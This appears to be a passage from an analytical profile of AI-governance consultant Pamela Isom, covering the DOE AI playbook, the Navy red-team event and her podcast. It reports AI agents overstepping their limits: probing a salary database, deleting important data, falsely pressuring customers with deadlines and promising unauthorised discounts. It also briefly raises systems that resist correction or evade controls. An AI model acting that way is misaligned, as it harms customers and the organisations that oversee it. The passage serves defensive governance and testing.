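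The playbook's timing was also unlucky, because AITO released it about three and a half months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Oak Ridge copy is mostly about models that classify things or predict numbers. None of its entries covers made-up answers from chatbots or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. Some of the advice still applies. One entry, written for cloud accounts, recommends that organisations "minimize the gap between granted permissions and used permissions", which is just as sensible for an AI agent with access to someone's email.

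The department's September 2024 compliance plan promised an update to the 2022 playbook, but there is no public sign that one appeared. According to GovCIO Media's *Energy Leaders Eye Next Phase of AI*, Gardy Rosius, an associate deputy chief information officer, said in late 2023 that a second version of the department's AI playbook was on its way. He may have meant the department's reference guide to generative AI, which the department published in 2024 and now plans to issue in a third version.

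The Department of Energy's October 2025 compliance plan cites NIST's companion playbook and a NIST supplement on generative AI instead of the Playbook. The department also intends to develop "a standardized procedure in analyzing AI tools", though it already had a catalogue to start from. It is unclear whether the Playbook's interactive version is still online.

The Department of Energy still needs something like the playbook. Its policy on chatbots and similar tools is *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). To speed up deployment, the policy requires the department's leaders to let accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, assess, mitigate and accept the risks of using AI. Many of those officials will not be AI specialists, and they will have to know what can go wrong before they can accept the risk.

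## Consulting, testing and the "AI or Not" podcast since 2022

Isom now sells advice on the kind of governance she used to practise. She is the founder and chief executive of IsAdvice & Consulting, according to *Pamela K. Isom*, a profile on the website of the American Security Project, a national-security think tank. She also teaches AI strategy and governance to leaders at the training centers of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, has certified her as an auditor of AI and autonomous systems. The profile is the only source for most of this, and it lists no clients or results, so it is hard to judge how well the consulting works.

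The profile also lists her as principal investigator of a Department of Energy-supported research project on AI for microgrids, which are small local electricity networks that can keep running when disconnected from the main grid. Brandon Lozano, the firm's lead AI engineer, described what is almost certainly the same project in the June 2026 AI or Not episode *Brandon Lozano and Pamela Isom*. The team is building a database to make microgrids easier to plan. The information planners need is spread across separate organisations, some of it in handwritten documents, so they pay consultants or rely on whatever their one software package can do. Lozano thought faster analysis would make people more willing to invest. He withheld details for research security and reported no results.

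### The Navy's AI test event

According to the American Security Project profile, the Navy selected IsAdvice in 2025 for its Robust AI Test and Evaluation effort (RAITE), and Isom worked on the red and purple teams. The Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center organises RAITE and calls it the Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event. Its 2025 notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *Navy RFI*, describes a contest between red and blue teams on a "cyber-physical range", where they can test machines and their surroundings as well as software. Physical testing matters because an attacker may be able to fool a drone's camera without breaking into its computer.

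According to NSWC Crane, the blue team at the October 2024 event supplied the AI capabilities, the red team attacked them by cyber or physical means, and the purple team observed. Elsewhere, a purple team usually combines attackers and defenders, so it is unclear whether Isom's purple-team work involved attacking or defending.

The event has grown quickly. The first, in September 2023, lasted four days and drew nearly 50 people (Gray, 2023, *NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event*). For 2025 the organisers chose more than 50 organisations (Intelligence Community News, *Greystones Group to join RAITE 2025*). One of them, the contractor Greystones, expected to work on detecting data poisoning and on simulated attacks that use language models. There is no public account of what IsAdvice tested or found. Being selected alongside 50 others is modest evidence of expertise,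 but it suggests that Isom has had some practice with the attacks that AITO's 2021 briefing only listed.

### The podcast

Isom started *AI or Not* in mid-2024, and it had reached 65 episodes by August 2026. A new episode comes out every other Tuesday. She usually asks guests about their career and then their specialty, and ends by asking for "words of wisdom" or a call to action. The guests are mostly executives, engineers and consultants. They have included the director of a nuclear weapons laboratory and, according to the episode notes, a retired IBM Fellow who is developing a way to detect brain injury in newborns.

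Many guests already work with her. Lozano is on her staff, for example, and others sit on committees with her. She rarely challenges them, and often restates their argument before agreeing with it, so the show is a better guide to what worries her than to whether the worry is justified. Her fullest statement of her own views is probably CyberArk's *Red teaming AI governance* (2026), in which she was the guest. CyberArk sells identity security tools, which control who or what can log in to a system.

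### What an AI agent should be allowed to do

An AI agent is software that takes actions for its user, such as sending an email or changing a customer's record, instead of only answering questions. Isom discussed agents in April 2026 with James Imanian, a cybersecurity executive at CyberArk, in the AI or Not episode *James Imanian and Pamela Isom*, with Imanian making most of the argument.

Imanian began with identity. Software already has its own credentials, called machine identities, which it uses when one server needs data from another. He said CyberArk's surveys had found about 42 machine identities for every human one in an organisation, and later 82 or 83. CyberArk profits from this problem, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. Agents will add to the total. He places them between people and machines because each acts individually, as an employee does, but can also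 create more agents and work all night.

He therefore thinks each agent should have a unique identity. The practical case is strong, because if an agent uses an employee's login, the records will show the employee's name beside everything the agent did. The company also can't cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee. Isom called this "a complicated governance model" that needed playbooks, but did not propose any rules for it.

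As a business owner, Isom said, she has to keep track of which permissions she has granted and when to remove them. She sometimes raises a permission for a particular job and admits it is easy to forget to lower it again. In *Sarah Sullivan and Pamela Isom*, a 2025 episode of AI or Not, she said people should not give an agent all their permissions, just as they should not give them all to a human assistant, however much they trust that person. Her main advice to security chiefs in the CyberArk interview was "don't over-delegate authority".

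Neither Isom nor Imanian said much about logging, although the promotional notes for their episode include the question of what an organisation should log. Imanian gave one example of a failure, in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant collected information inside an organisation without leaving an entry in the audit log. Isom has called more generally for better "data lineage", a record of where data came from and how it moved. A useful log for an agent would also have to show who gave it the task and which permission it used for each action. Otherwise an investigator could see that a file had changed but not why.

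Imanian then considered an agent that enters a system a person would know to avoid. An employee with a routine task knows not to look up colleagues' salaries, even if nothing prevents it, but an agent may try to open the salary database if that would help it finish. He recommended locking down the environment and giving the agent only the access it needs, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent knowing what is appropriate.

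Limits on internal access may not be enough. If a misconfiguration connected the agent to the internet, it might reach other organisations' systems, so the company would also have to control its outside connections.

Chad Ratashak, a consultant on AI risk, went further in the July 2026 AI or Not episode *Chad Ratashak and Pamela Isom*. He tells clients to assume that a coding agent will delete something important within six months, and to keep backups where it can't reach them. He argued that the error rate matters less than the damage one error can do, because agents take so many actions. If an agent gets each action right 99.9 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 actions is about 63 percent.

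But he also said that the difference between 92 and 97 percent accuracy shouldn't affect how a company designs its defences. Over 1,000 actions, 92 percent accuracy means 80 mistakes and 97 percent means 30, and someone has to find and repair them. Backups also don't help when an agent leaks a document instead of deleting it.

Isom agreed with him and connected his advice to adversarial testing and business continuity planning. She had brought a similar attitude from government. In AI or Not's *Evan Benjamin and Pamela Isom* (2025), she recalled that the view of cyberattacks there was always that "it's not a matter of if, it's a matter of when".

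### Testing the organisation as well as the model

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its technical permissions. Isom gave CyberArk the example of a customer-service agent that promises discounts or airline tickets that company policy doesn't allow. "It was trained, but it was not tested," she said. In another example, a sales agent learns that nervous customers decide faster, so it starts telling them they must decide within 24 hours. A list of the systems this agent can enter would not reveal the problem, because it has permission to talk to customers.

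Her remedy is to "red team the governance". Testers find out whether the agent will make an improper promise, and then how long the organisation takes to notice. The organisation might discover the airline ticket through its own checks, or only when a customer complains or the accounts don't balance. She distinguishes this from an audit, which checks whether people follow documented procedures, while a red team looks for flaws, including flaws in those procedures, before somebody else finds them.

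One of her clients built an AI "shopper" that poses as a student trying to enrol. The client uses it to check, without the staff's knowledge, whether they admit only eligible students, offer discounts they shouldn't and refer difficult cases to someone senior. Isom said officials there tended to follow a new policy for 60 or 90 days and then go back to their old habits, which an annual audit could easily miss.

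This is a sensible use of an agent, but it involves deceiving employees. Isom said the aim was to test the process, not to find fault with people, though an employee who gave the wrong discount might still feel blamed. She did not discuss what the client tells its staff afterwards.

She wants people from across the organisation to choose the scenarios, because a cybersecurity team may not see an improper discount as its concern. "That's where experts like me come in," she added. Isom has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they neglect governance, and she gave no figures for what such tests cost or how many problems they find. Her examples are still plausible, and one came from her own experience. When she was moving house, a removal company's AI agent counted the parts of one set of exercise equipment as separate items and produced a huge invoice. She had to call several times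 before she reached a person, who corrected it. She concluded that the company had tested only the requests it expected, and that an agent needs a clear point for handing over to a human.

### AI inside purchased software

Ratashak's main argument on AI or Not was that suppliers have added generative AI to ordinary products such as Microsoft Office, Zoom and Google Search, so a company may have AI without ever deciding to adopt it. By default, he said, "we use AI without any policy or training". He recommends that companies list their software, check which products have AI features and decide whether to disable them.

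Isom has also raised the problem of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. She thinks it often starts when someone needs an answer quickly and believes the company disapproves of AI, so they use a personal device. A ban may lead employees to put company information into tools the company can't monitor. She would permit AI where possible, train people to use it and explain any restrictions. She also wants every business to have a policy on AI transcription of meetings. She dislikes using AI to summarise her own meetings, because it leaves out points she considers important and checking the summary takes about as long as writing one.

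Isom asked Ratashak how a company should keep an inventory now that it has agents and coding assistants as well as laptops and servers. He replied with his advice about backups, which left the question mostly unanswered. She had reason to ask, since GAO had told Energy to correct its own list of AI uses. Purchased AI is harder to keep track of because a supplier can add an AI feature in an update after the company has finished its list.

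Buyers also have to know whether a product works as advertised. Isom told CyberArk that procurement teams often accept suppliers' claims without checking them, and that a formal checkpoint isn't enough unless someone tests whether it catches problems. In the AI or Not episode with Benjamin, an AI specialist, she asked for simpler model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model can do and where it fails. She said buyers shouldn't have to be technicians to understand a model card, and that developers could put the technical material in a separate system card. Simpler model cards would help buyers ask better questions, though developers would still be describing their own products.

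### What has changed since her government years

Isom told CyberArk that while she was at Energy she had expected AI to take off, but not that people would depend so heavily on generative AI. She had thought organisations would adopt it "more strategically", but said many took it up to keep pace with others. Her emphasis has moved from the accuracy of a model's predictions to how much authority an AI agent has, a subject the Playbook hardly covers.

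Isom still talks about a "moral compass", but she has changed, or at least broadened, her view of who supplies it. In February 2022 she said it was the developer. In the anniversary episode with Lozano, she said that every company has ethics policies and must apply them to its models and data as well as its people. This suits a market in which most companies buy their AI from someone else. She is also still concerned about corrupted data, but now addresses that concern to company boards. In the AI or Not episode with Imanian, she warned that poisoned data would misguide a company's strategy.

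The main lesson Isom took from Energy was not to work in isolation. She told CyberArk that teams there had been asking Congress to fund similar AI projects without consulting one another, and that the AI Advancement Council was mainly meant to stop this. "I believe it was successful," she said. She gave no example of a duplicate project the council had prevented, and the department still had trouble counting its AI research projects in 2024. She now hopes to solve a similar problem with federated data, which lets her energy clients contribute to a shared analysis without exposing their information to one another.

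Isom still has ties to the Department of Energy. It supports her microgrid research, and in the AI or Not episode *Kim Budil and Pamela Isom* (2026) she said she was looking for ways to help its Genesis Mission succeed. Her praise for the mission is therefore not disinterested.

### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Isom came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in that episode. She asked Budil, who directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was real or hype. Budil thought claims that AGI was imminent were hype, but she was uneasy about releasing a powerful technology without thinking through its effects, and noted that private companies, not governments, were driving this one. She wanted national laboratories involved because they work in the public interest and look for ways a technology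 could do harm.

Isom agreed that people should be thinking about this, but her answer was brief. She said that AI can't top the human brain and advised listeners to "pay attention and partake in the research". Her claim about the brain is a weak reason for reassurance, because a system can do serious damage without surpassing people at everything. Her own example of the agent with too much authority involves no exceptional intelligence.

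She speaks about control more often, but usually means that users should stay in charge of their tools. She told Sullivan about a woman who said she had married an AI-powered hologram. Isom thought this was going too far, but liked that the woman still decided what the hologram did. Isom's advice to anyone who treats AI as an ally was "Don't let it run wild." In her conversations with CyberArk, Imanian, Sullivan and Budil, she did not mention that an AI system might resist correction or hide what it was doing. The limits and handovers to humans she recommended could reduce the harm from such a system, but only if it could not evade them, and a test for improper discounts would not show whether it could.
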